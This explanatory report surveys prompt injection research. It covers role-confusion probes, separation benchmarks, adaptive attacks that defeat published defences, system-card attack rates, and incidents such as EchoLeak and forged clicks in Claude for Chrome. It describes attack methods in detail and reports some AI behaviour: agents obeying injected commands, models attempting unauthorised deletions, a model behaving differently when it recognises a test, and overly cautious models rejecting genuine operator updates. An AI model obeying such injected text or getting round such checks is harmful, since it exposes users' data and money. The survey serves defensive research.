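Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but he is troubled by the remaining 11%. He also describes an attack he doubts any version of the classifier could catch, in which the instructions for a software package tell the agent to run a routine-looking setup command that steals data. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

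The Rule of Two accepts human approval as sufficient supervision for an agent with all three properties, but the classifier's results cast doubt on this. If people miss most dangerous commands, their approval may satisfy the rule without making the agent much safer. Meta is researching oversight agents that could approve actions in place of people, but an attacker may be able to deceive those as well.

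People seem to pay more attention when the question is bigger. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap may exist because a plan contains more to disagree with, but it is still a reason to ask the clerk about a few large or unusual payments and let the payment software handle the small ones. Asking too often also leads people to switch the questions off. 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

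## Whether models recognise the label or the style

Training a model to rank instructions by role label works only if the model relies on the label. In the invoice case, the host software correctly labels the supplier's email as a tool result, but the forged notice inside it is written in the operator's style. A model that relies on the label can learn to ignore such notices however they are worded. If it relies on style instead, anyone who can write like an operator can give it instructions with the operator's authority. This also matters for message authentication, because the result of a signature check usually reaches the model only through a label.

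Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, that models rely mostly on the style of a text rather than its label. They investigated this by examining the models' internal activations.

### Probes that learn only the label

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. To train a probe for roles, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text unrelated to chat and put each one under five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical under every label, so the probe could tell the copies apart only by learning how the label changes the activations of the words that follow it. The researchers also added filler text so that the probe could not infer the label from a passage's position. A probe trained on ordinary conversations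 could learn either the label or the style, because the user's messages carry a user label and also sound like a user.

For a token with activations *h*, the probe gives each role *r* the probability

*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where training sets the weights *w* and *b*, and the sum runs over all the roles *s*. Ye and colleagues call the probability of "user" a token's Userness, and likewise for the other roles. Because the probabilities add up to 100%, a token that scores high on one role must score low on the rest.

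The researchers then tried the probes on a real conversation about growing tomatoes, generated with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the assistant's text averaged 96% Assistantness and the user's text 74% Userness. With every label removed, the figures were 92% and 75%. The probes had learned only the effect of labels, so this suggests that a text's style produces much the same activations as a label does. When they put the whole conversation under a user label, the assistant's text still scored 92% for Assistantness and only 1% for Userness.

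### User-style text labelled as tool output

An agent that reads a forged request on a web page faces a similar conflict between label and style. To reproduce it, Ye and colleagues took users' messages from 200 real conversations and labelled them as tool output. If models recognised the text by its label, Userness would fall to about zero.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under the tool label | Toolness under the tool label |
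|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong label lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. These scores come from the middle of each model, but the pattern was similar at other depths.

The next experiment compared the scores with the success of attacks. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a Wikipedia page in which the researchers had hidden a command to upload a file of credentials. They placed the same command in 212 different frames. Some explicitly stated who the text came from, some used the message format of another company's model, and some gave no hint of a source. Frames that named the user as the source made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5% by Userness, so an attacker may not need to imitate a user's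 style. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. With text forged to pass as the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose from 9% in the least confused group to 90% in the most confused.

For system text, position seems to matter more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text near the start of the input scored close to 100% for Systemness, while a correctly labelled system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. Ye and colleagues leave open whether other models do the same. If they do, a model might not treat an operator's rule change partway through a conversation as a system message.

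### What the probes can show

The probes show that style and label shift the activations in overlapping directions, and that style usually shifts them more. Ye and colleagues conclude that, to a model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one, but their data don't rule out that the label leaves another trace. The tool label raised Toolness in every model, and a model could also store the label in a form that a linear probe misses.

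Userness is strongly linked to successful attacks, but the cause of the link is less certain. The researchers chose the frames, so the frames must account for the difference in success. However, a frame could raise Userness and separately make the command more persuasive. Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for the role each frame claimed, and Userness still predicted success. Its coefficient was 6.01, so an increase of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The regression rules out the simplest alternative, that naming the user works for some reason unrelated to Userness, but other differences between frames could still explain the link.

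A more direct test would change the activations without changing the text. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Readable Before Actionable* with a related signal in smaller models. They put the same command either in a request to carry it out or in a request to summarise it, and computed the direction in which the activations differed. In Qwen-2.5-7B, altering the activations along that direction at layers 18 to 22 changed which tool the model chose in 82% to 98% of cases. Doing so at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, although a probe could already read the difference at those earlier layers. On simulated attacks, adjusting the same direction left the attack success rate close to the original 34.6%, whereas adjusting a direction computed from earlier successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21.2%.

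This shows that a signal can be easy to read and still have little influence on whether an attack succeeds. It doesn't refute Ye and colleagues, whose probes measure the effect of labels, not of how a request presents a command. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. One direction best separated cases where the model obeyed the system message from cases where it obeyed the user. Adding that direction to the activations raised obedience to the system message only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while adding an average of four other directions raised it to 53.0%. Such experiments need careful controls, since *Who is In Charge?* reports that even random directions made a model more compliant.

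The correlation holds in two other models. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B and compared injected prompts with 1,000 harmless ones in the same format. They scored Systemness by how often it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, and 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones. A method that measures how far the model's attention has moved from the user's task did better on successful attacks, scoring 0.95 and 0.89. Role confusion may therefore be one part of a successful injection, or a side effect of it.

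All this evidence comes from models whose weights are public. Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and ran the 1,000 attempts on the smallest. Outsiders cannot run the same probes on the leading commercial models, because they have no access to the activations.

### Telling a task from its data

Researchers can test a commercial model's behaviour without seeing inside it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the SEP benchmark, which some of the same researchers later used to test ASIDE. The benchmark inserts an unrelated question with a one-word answer into either a task's instructions or its data. In one item, the task is to judge whether a passage about a failed product launch is positive or negative, and the inserted question is what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model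 has answered the question.

The researchers ran every item both ways, and the separation score is

sep = (items answered only when the question is an instruction) / (all items answered when it is an instruction).

GPT-4 answered about 7,600 of the 9,160 questions when they were given as instructions. It ignored only about 1,600 of those 7,600 when they appeared in the data, which gave it a score of 20.8%. The nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Gemma-2B scored highest, but it answered only 37% of the questions when they were given as instructions.

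These scores are less damning than they look, because the models had no dedicated place for data. Zverev and colleagues put it in the user message, and a chat model has good reason to answer a user's question. When they marked the data and told GPT-4 never to follow instructions in it, its score rose to 95.3%. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped write the benchmark, and it still answered roughly 400 questions that it should have ignored. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of questions they answered when they were supposed to answer fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

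### Conflicts between system and user

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when messages labelled system and user conflict. For example, the system message might demand at least ten sentences and the user message fewer than five. They built 1,200 cases from 100 writing tasks, six kinds of conflict and both ways of assigning the demands to the two messages, and a program could check every answer. Six models from 2024 met a single demand 75% to 91% of the time. When the demands conflicted, the models followed the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average.

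Geng and colleagues then numbered the two demands and added a rule stating which should take priority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 20.3% to 76.8% with the rule in the system message, and to 77.7% with it in the user message. All six models scored higher with the rule in the user message, some slightly and others by a lot, so they responded to the rule's content and gave no extra weight to the system label. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) add in the version published at the AAAI conference that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus, all of which an attacker can make in an email, influenced the models more than the system and user roles did.

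Newer models give a more mixed picture. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 such conflicts and isolated the effect of the label. To do this, they also put both instructions in the user message and measured how often the model followed the first one. Subtracting this from the share of cases in which the model obeyed a system message shows how much the label adds:

| Model | Effect of the system label, in percentage points |
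|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| Two Llama models | −26 and −29 |

The label clearly affects three of the eight models. One of them is gpt-oss-20b, in which Ye and colleagues found a strong effect of style, so the same model can be influenced by both. Style also had less effect on these three models than on the Llamas. When the user's message read like a jailbreak, the Llamas followed the system message at most 2% of the time, while the other three showed no comparable drop. However, all the instructions concerned matters such as format and wording, and none came from a tool.

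### Shortcuts learned in training

Behaviour alone can't reveal why a model passes a test. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, then gave it a system message telling it to refuse certain requests, such as those for personal investment advice. They added an instruction to ignore these limits, either in the user message or in the system message. A model that understood roles would refuse when the instruction was in the user message and comply when it was in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time in the first case and 99.2% in the second. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to the source of the instruction.

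The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it could not memorise attacks. The model resisted many attacks afterwards, but its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training fixed this and raised resistance to one set of attacks from 33% to 96%.

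The improved model had another weakness because it treated whatever came first as the privileged instruction. When Wang and colleagues put a few bland sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system message, accuracy in one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Shifting the numbers that encode each token's position, without changing the text, had a similar effect. This fits the later finding by Ye and colleagues that position determines Systemness.

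More training examples can remove each shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expect the model to find others. They therefore made the real signal stronger. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token normally has position *k* + 1. They gave it

*k* + 1 + *d*,

with a gap *d* of 256 or 512, and trained the model on the new numbering. As with source vectors, an attacker cannot change these numbers by writing text. With the original training examples, resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt rose from 33% to 62% on Llama and from 70% to 92% on Gemma-2-9B. Resistance to attempts to make the model grant access improved less, from 33% to 37% and from 37% to 50%. Training the model to pay more attention to the markers between messages made little difference.

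### Resistance without separation

Developers who train models to follow a hierarchy can accept much of this evidence and reply that they care about what the model does. The training in IH-Challenge helped even against unfamiliar false claims of authority. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved results on conflicting instructions by about 20 percentage points and lowered attack success by up to 20 points.

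Ye and colleagues' own results suggest that a model can confuse the source of a command and still decline to carry it out. They attacked six OpenAI models with standard injections, in a test where the user had warned the agent about malicious commands. Five of the models followed at most 2% of the injections, while gpt-oss-20b followed 26%. The five included gpt-oss-120b, which had read user-style text as 85% user even under a tool label.

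Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to memorised attacks, which would leave a model exposed to new ones. They also point out a drawback that attack benchmarks do not measure. A model that cannot tell who is asking can protect itself only by distrusting certain kinds of request from everyone. An invoice assistant trained this way might reject every message that raises the payment limit, including the operator's genuine notice in June as well as the forged one. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 behaved much like this when it refused to let the system message lift its own restrictions. This fault is serious when an operator needs to send the assistant new instructions, though tolerable if its rules never change.

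The evidence so far shows that style clearly affects how models represent a text's source, and that some models also use the label. Nobody has established how much of the resistance in well-trained models comes from the label.

### A test that could decide it

Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to find out whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it to recognise more attack patterns. Models with stronger source signals would be natural ones to test, such as those that use the position gap or the rotated embeddings that Zverev and colleagues used to raise SEP scores in ASIDE. The test has to use text whose style contradicts its label, because a probe that tells the labels apart in neutral text may only be detecting the difference that ASIDE builds into the input. It also has to measure Userness and attack success on the same examples, including attacks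 unlike any in training.

If Userness and attack success both fell sharply, that would be good evidence that models can learn to recognise the label and that doing so protects them. If attacks failed while Userness stayed near 80%, the trainers would be right that clean separation is unnecessary. If Userness fell but attacks kept working, the problem would be how the model uses the label, and better marking would not fix it. Researchers could then raise or lower Userness directly in the activations, leaving the text unchanged, to see whether attack success changes with it.

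A simpler test would work on commercial models too. The tester sends the notice about the €10,000 limit twice with identical wording, once as a genuine operator message and once inside a supplier's email. A model that recognises the label should accept the first and ignore the second, while one that relies on style will treat them alike. If it refuses both, a benchmark containing only the email would still give it a perfect score.

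## Whether defences hold against attackers who adapt

An assistant that refuses every forged notice on a test list may have learned only to recognise those notices. The attacker who wrote the invoice email can keep rewording the notice until a version works. Engineers who favour separation or limits expect repeated rewording to defeat any trained model eventually, while developers who train models hope to make it too slow and expensive to be worth trying.

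### Fixed lists and adaptive tests

In a static test, researchers write the attacks beforehand and run each one unchanged. These tests are easy to run and repeat. But the attacks on a public list usually worked on some earlier model, and developers have had time to train against them, so a low success rate may show only that developers fixed known problems. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIArena* that many defences that first looked effective later turned out to have limited robustness.

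An adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls attackers "defense-adaptive" if they know how the defence works and design around it, and "iterative-adaptive" if they try an injection, watch what the agent does and revise the injection. The attacker who wrote the invoice email could do both. They can't watch the firm's assistant at work, but they may be able to buy the same product, test versions of the email on their own account and send the firm only the one that worked.

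Static and adaptive tests can give opposite results. In *PISmith* (2026), every static attack on GPT-5-nano failed, but an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning reached a 95% success rate with at most ten attempts per task. The Italian institute AI4I (2026) found a similar gap for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Static templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after a refusal, usually within one or two revisions.

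### Twelve defences under attack

The best-known adaptive test is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which attacked 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences are mainly against prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly against jailbreaks.

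| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Detectors | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every trial |
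| Secret knowledge | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

For comparison, Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it, and when Nasr and colleagues ran those attacks against Spotlighting, as few as 1% succeeded.

Data Sentinel and MELON are defences based on secrets. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and rejects the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text. Attackers defeated MELON with instructions that applied only to the first run.

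Nasr and colleagues used four methods, choosing whichever seemed most likely to work against each defence. All four repeatedly propose attacks, score the results and revise the best attempts. The gradient method uses the model's internal numbers to choose better tokens. The reinforcement learning method trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. In the search method, a language model writes eight new versions at a time, a second model rates the target's response from 1 to 10, and the program builds on the most promising versions. In the fourth method, people write the attacks.

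The search method could query the target up to 800 times in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table compares it with one fixed attack from the benchmark:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
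| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. But the search succeeded against it in three-quarters of the scenarios, and half of those successes took 58 queries or fewer. Some defences helped. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate on both models, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues believe a search with a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well, though they did not test this.

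More than 500 people entered the human contest, which had $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded, and together they beat every challenge. The automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them. Comparing a crowd with a single run of a program exaggerates the human advantage, however. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

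### Which positions the attacks tested

These results are strong evidence against relying on training or on marks in the text. They are weaker evidence about other defences, because Nasr and colleagues did not test marks inside the model (such as ASIDE's rotated embeddings), message authentication, or limits on what an agent can do.

They also left out CaMeL and similar designs, because an agent that plans before it reads untrusted text was bound to resist the attack in most of their scenarios. They suggest testing such designs on tasks where the plan depends on that text. They also excluded AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic. Those tasks are the most like the invoice assistant, where an adaptive attacker could leave CaMeL's plan unchanged and look for an amount or account that the policy accepts.

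### Rates for newer models

Companies publish the results of their own tests in safety reports called system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack contests. VentureBeat covered the card for Opus 4.6, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) compared the coding results for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The July 2026 figures come from a comparison in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). A dash means the headline figure leaves that condition unclear.

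| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Attacker adapted | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" attacks | 1 | 4.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" attacks | 10 | 33.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" attacks | 100 | 63% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 | 78.6% | Yes | Off |
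| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 | 57.1% | Yes | On |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Yes | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Yes | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 comparison | 15 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July 2026 comparison | 15 | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 comparison | 1 | 3.1% | – | – |
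| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 comparison | 15 | 20.0% | – | – |

Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but attackers usually succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen, even with safeguards on. So someone choosing a model for an invoice assistant would learn little from how well it resisted attacks in the coding environment.

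In the July comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable to one attempt than Opus 5 was to fifteen. Anthropic published the comparison and its own models did best, so an independent repeat would be useful, but a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss. Newer versions don't always improve much. For example, GPT-5.5 had scored 20.8% and Sol scored 20.0%. Schneier thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

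Comparing different companies' cards is harder because the companies use different tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with tools from Gray Swan and with 129 browser environments of its own, while OpenAI used an internal test of connections to outside services for GPT-5.5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates in OpenAI's tests when the injection arrived directly in the chat and higher ones when it came through tools or outside content, as it does in the invoice email.

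Google released Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi describes its resistance to injection as "world class", but notes that it recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, with unclear effects on the results. If it is more careful when it suspects a test, its scores will overstate its resistance in ordinary use. In *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, Google accepts that no detector catches every injection and describes fixed rules outside the model that limit which addresses the agent may contact.

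Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November 2026, so the table no longer covers the best ones available. The new models may not be more robust. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had to adjust both models before release because they had become worse at resisting jailbreaks.

Public contests test many companies' models against the same attackers. In a 2026 contest run by Gray Swan with the British and American governments' AI security institutes and several developers, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They averaged nearly 600 attacks each, which gave them plenty of opportunity to adapt. To succeed, contestants had to hijack the agent and keep the user from noticing. They succeeded at least once against every model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

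In an earlier contest, in spring 2025, attackers made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time (Gray Swan, 2025). Zou (2025) reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. An attacker who doesn't know which model the firm uses could therefore practise on a different one and still have a reasonable chance of success.

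### How a small rate grows

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When OpenAI hired people to attack its retrained GPT-5-Mini, about 4 attempts in 1,000 succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 different invoices would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who sent 500 would have an 87% chance.

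This also shows why a published rate needs a clear denominator. Fable 5's 0.41% would be excellent if it were the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, but if it were the share of single attempts that succeeded, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, and the system cards make it possible to see how far the formula is off:

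| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are lower, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 9.4% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%, but even unlimited attempts would break only half the scenarios. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the rate, because later attempts are better than the first. A test therefore has to allow 200 attempts to reliably measure the success rate for that many.

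Attacks on firms that use the same model and similar instructions also tend to succeed or fail together. If somebody sends one email to 10,000 such firms and each has a 0.4% chance of paying, 40 will pay on average, but the actual number might be close to zero or far above 40.

### Training on more attacks

Developers often run an automated attacker against a model, collect the prompt injections that work and train the model to resist them. Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026) that training on a larger collection had left agents easier to hijack. The result comes from the PIPETTE paper by He and colleagues.

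Researchers ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection of injections, and tested both copies on 40 other tasks with three attacks that neither had seen. Two of these attacks revised their injections over about 250 attempts per task. Under the most successful attack, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%), and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11 (27.5%).

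"Easier to hijack" compares one trained model with another. He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so both kinds of training helped. They made three other comparisons, using a second model and another training method. Training on the larger collection gave worse results in two of them, but only by one or two tasks out of 40, and better results in the third, by one task. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a single pair of models.

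The more robust of the two copies also completed fewer ordinary tasks (54.64%) than the other copy (60.82%) or the model before training (61.86%). Some of its resistance may have come from abandoning tasks more readily.

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith found many versions of a few tricks. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is finished, repeating it brings more reward than looking for another. PISmith and RL-Hammer both reward variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacker got the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training a model on thousands of such variations teaches it to resist only one trick.

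To test this idea, the researchers used a language model to describe the strategy behind each injection. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the collected strategies explained a separate set of attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training. PIPETTE's attacker, which reached about 0.60, earns an extra reward of

*r* = *s*(1 − *E*),

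where *s* is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is how well known strategies explain it. A reworded copy of an old trick therefore earns almost nothing extra.

Adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against models trained with PIPETTE. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. But PIPETTE also trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request, so the improvement can't be credited to variety alone.

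Nasr and colleagues draw a related lesson from image recognition, where training made models truly robust only if researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. IH-Challenge generates its attacks this way, which may partly explain why its model held up fairly well against human attackers.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Deployed AI systems can fail in ways that a test of the model alone would miss. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's internal data by sending an email, without anyone clicking on anything. When an employee later asked Copilot a work question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the attacker's instructions. The email got past Microsoft's injection detector because it was written as if to a person.

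EchoLeak broke two trust boundaries. Outside email entered the same input as confidential documents, and Copilot's answer could then make the user's software contact an outside address. A model more resistant to injected instructions would have helped with the first problem, but blocking the outgoing request would have protected the data even if the model had followed the email's instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

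Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. The attacks ranged from a forged click in Claude for Chrome to poisoned memory. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, waited for the user to click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that the click was real. Manifold Security showed that another extension could imitate the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. The company rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

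The boundary that failed here was between the user and other software in the browser. The attacker did not have to deceive the model at all, so hierarchy training could not have prevented it. Browsers already record whether a click came from a person's device or from a script, and a script cannot change that record. Checking it is a simple use of trusted metadata. (An attacker would first have to get a hostile extension installed, which is more than the author of the invoice email can do.)

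Poisoned memory breaks a different boundary, between what an agent has read and the notes it later relies on.

Attackers are also placing injections on ordinary websites. Google searched an archive of the public web that grows by 2 to 3 billion pages a month, looking at blogs, forums and other static sites but not social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These included attempts to manipulate search results, steal data and delete files. Google also found harmless injections, such as requests that an agent write like a bird.

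All of these are attempts to make an agent follow instructions placed in a page it reads. The increase shows that more people are trying, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed. At the same pace, the number would triple in a year, but two scans are too few to establish a trend.

Google and the security company Forcepoint searched separately, and neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A detector that would fail an adaptive test may therefore still stop many of the attacks now on the web. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But Forcepoint also found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for any agent that could make one.

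## Whether a genuine sender makes an instruction legitimate

The false payment limit can still reach the payment tool in a genuine message, even if the host labels every text correctly, the models respect the labels, and nobody can forge a signature. An honest agent may read the limit in the supplier's email and repeat it.

### From origin to authority

Suppose the office assistant, acting as orchestrator, has a subagent read the email and report back:

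1. The subagent reads the €4,800 bill and the forged notice beneath it.
2. It writes a summary, which states that a bill for €4,800 has arrived and that the payment limit is now €10,000.
3. The host signs the summary as the subagent's message.
4. The orchestrator's software confirms that the subagent wrote the summary and that nobody has changed it.
5. The orchestrator concludes that the limit has gone up, and pays.

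The orchestrator's only mistake is to conclude that the limit has gone up because the subagent wrote that it had. That would follow if the subagent had learned of the new limit from someone entitled to set it, but the signature doesn't show where the subagent got its information.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar way for a request to reach the payment service. A user asks an orchestrator only to summarise invoices, but one email contains a payment request. The orchestrator passes that request to a finance subagent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only.

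The payment service can check the caller's login, but it can't check whether whoever prompted the payment had the "authority to cause" it, as *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) puts it. The clerk can't move money inside the bank but has the authority to cause a payment, so the bank can legitimately pay when the clerk asks. A supplier has the authority to cause the firm to consider a bill, but not to cause a change in the firm's payment limit, no matter how many honest agents pass the request along.

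### Leong's monitor

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested how much of this problem software outside the model can solve. The revised version of 20 October 2026, which withdraws several of the original claims, describes a reference monitor with two checks. It verifies a message authentication code on every stored record before the model sees the record, and it requires a permission token for every file deletion. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed files in a sandbox under this monitor:

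| What the model's software received | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record | 750 | The monitor rejected every record |
| A validly signed record asking for a deletion, with no token available | 150 | The models tried to delete in 105 trials, and the monitor blocked them all |
| The same, with a token for one folder and a target outside it | 108 | The monitor blocked every attempt |
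| The same, with a target inside the folder | 42 | The models deleted files in 31 trials |
| A legitimate request | 300 | The monitor allowed authorised deletions |

No file outside a token's scope disappeared in any of the 1,350 trials. Leong calls this a test of functional correctness, not an estimate of robustness. The 750 rejections happened before the software called any model, and code that compares two tags returns the same result each time. Running it 750 times shows that the programmer connected the check properly, but not how often a determined attacker would get around it, for example by stealing the key or using a tool that the monitor doesn't cover.

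The result on scope depends on which attacks the tester thought of. The model tried 34 times to delete something through a symbolic link, a shortcut inside the permitted folder that led outside it. The monitor followed the links and blocked the deletions. An earlier version of its check, which compared only the text of the file path, would have allowed all 34. Leong also found that the monitor accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future, and fixed the flaw.

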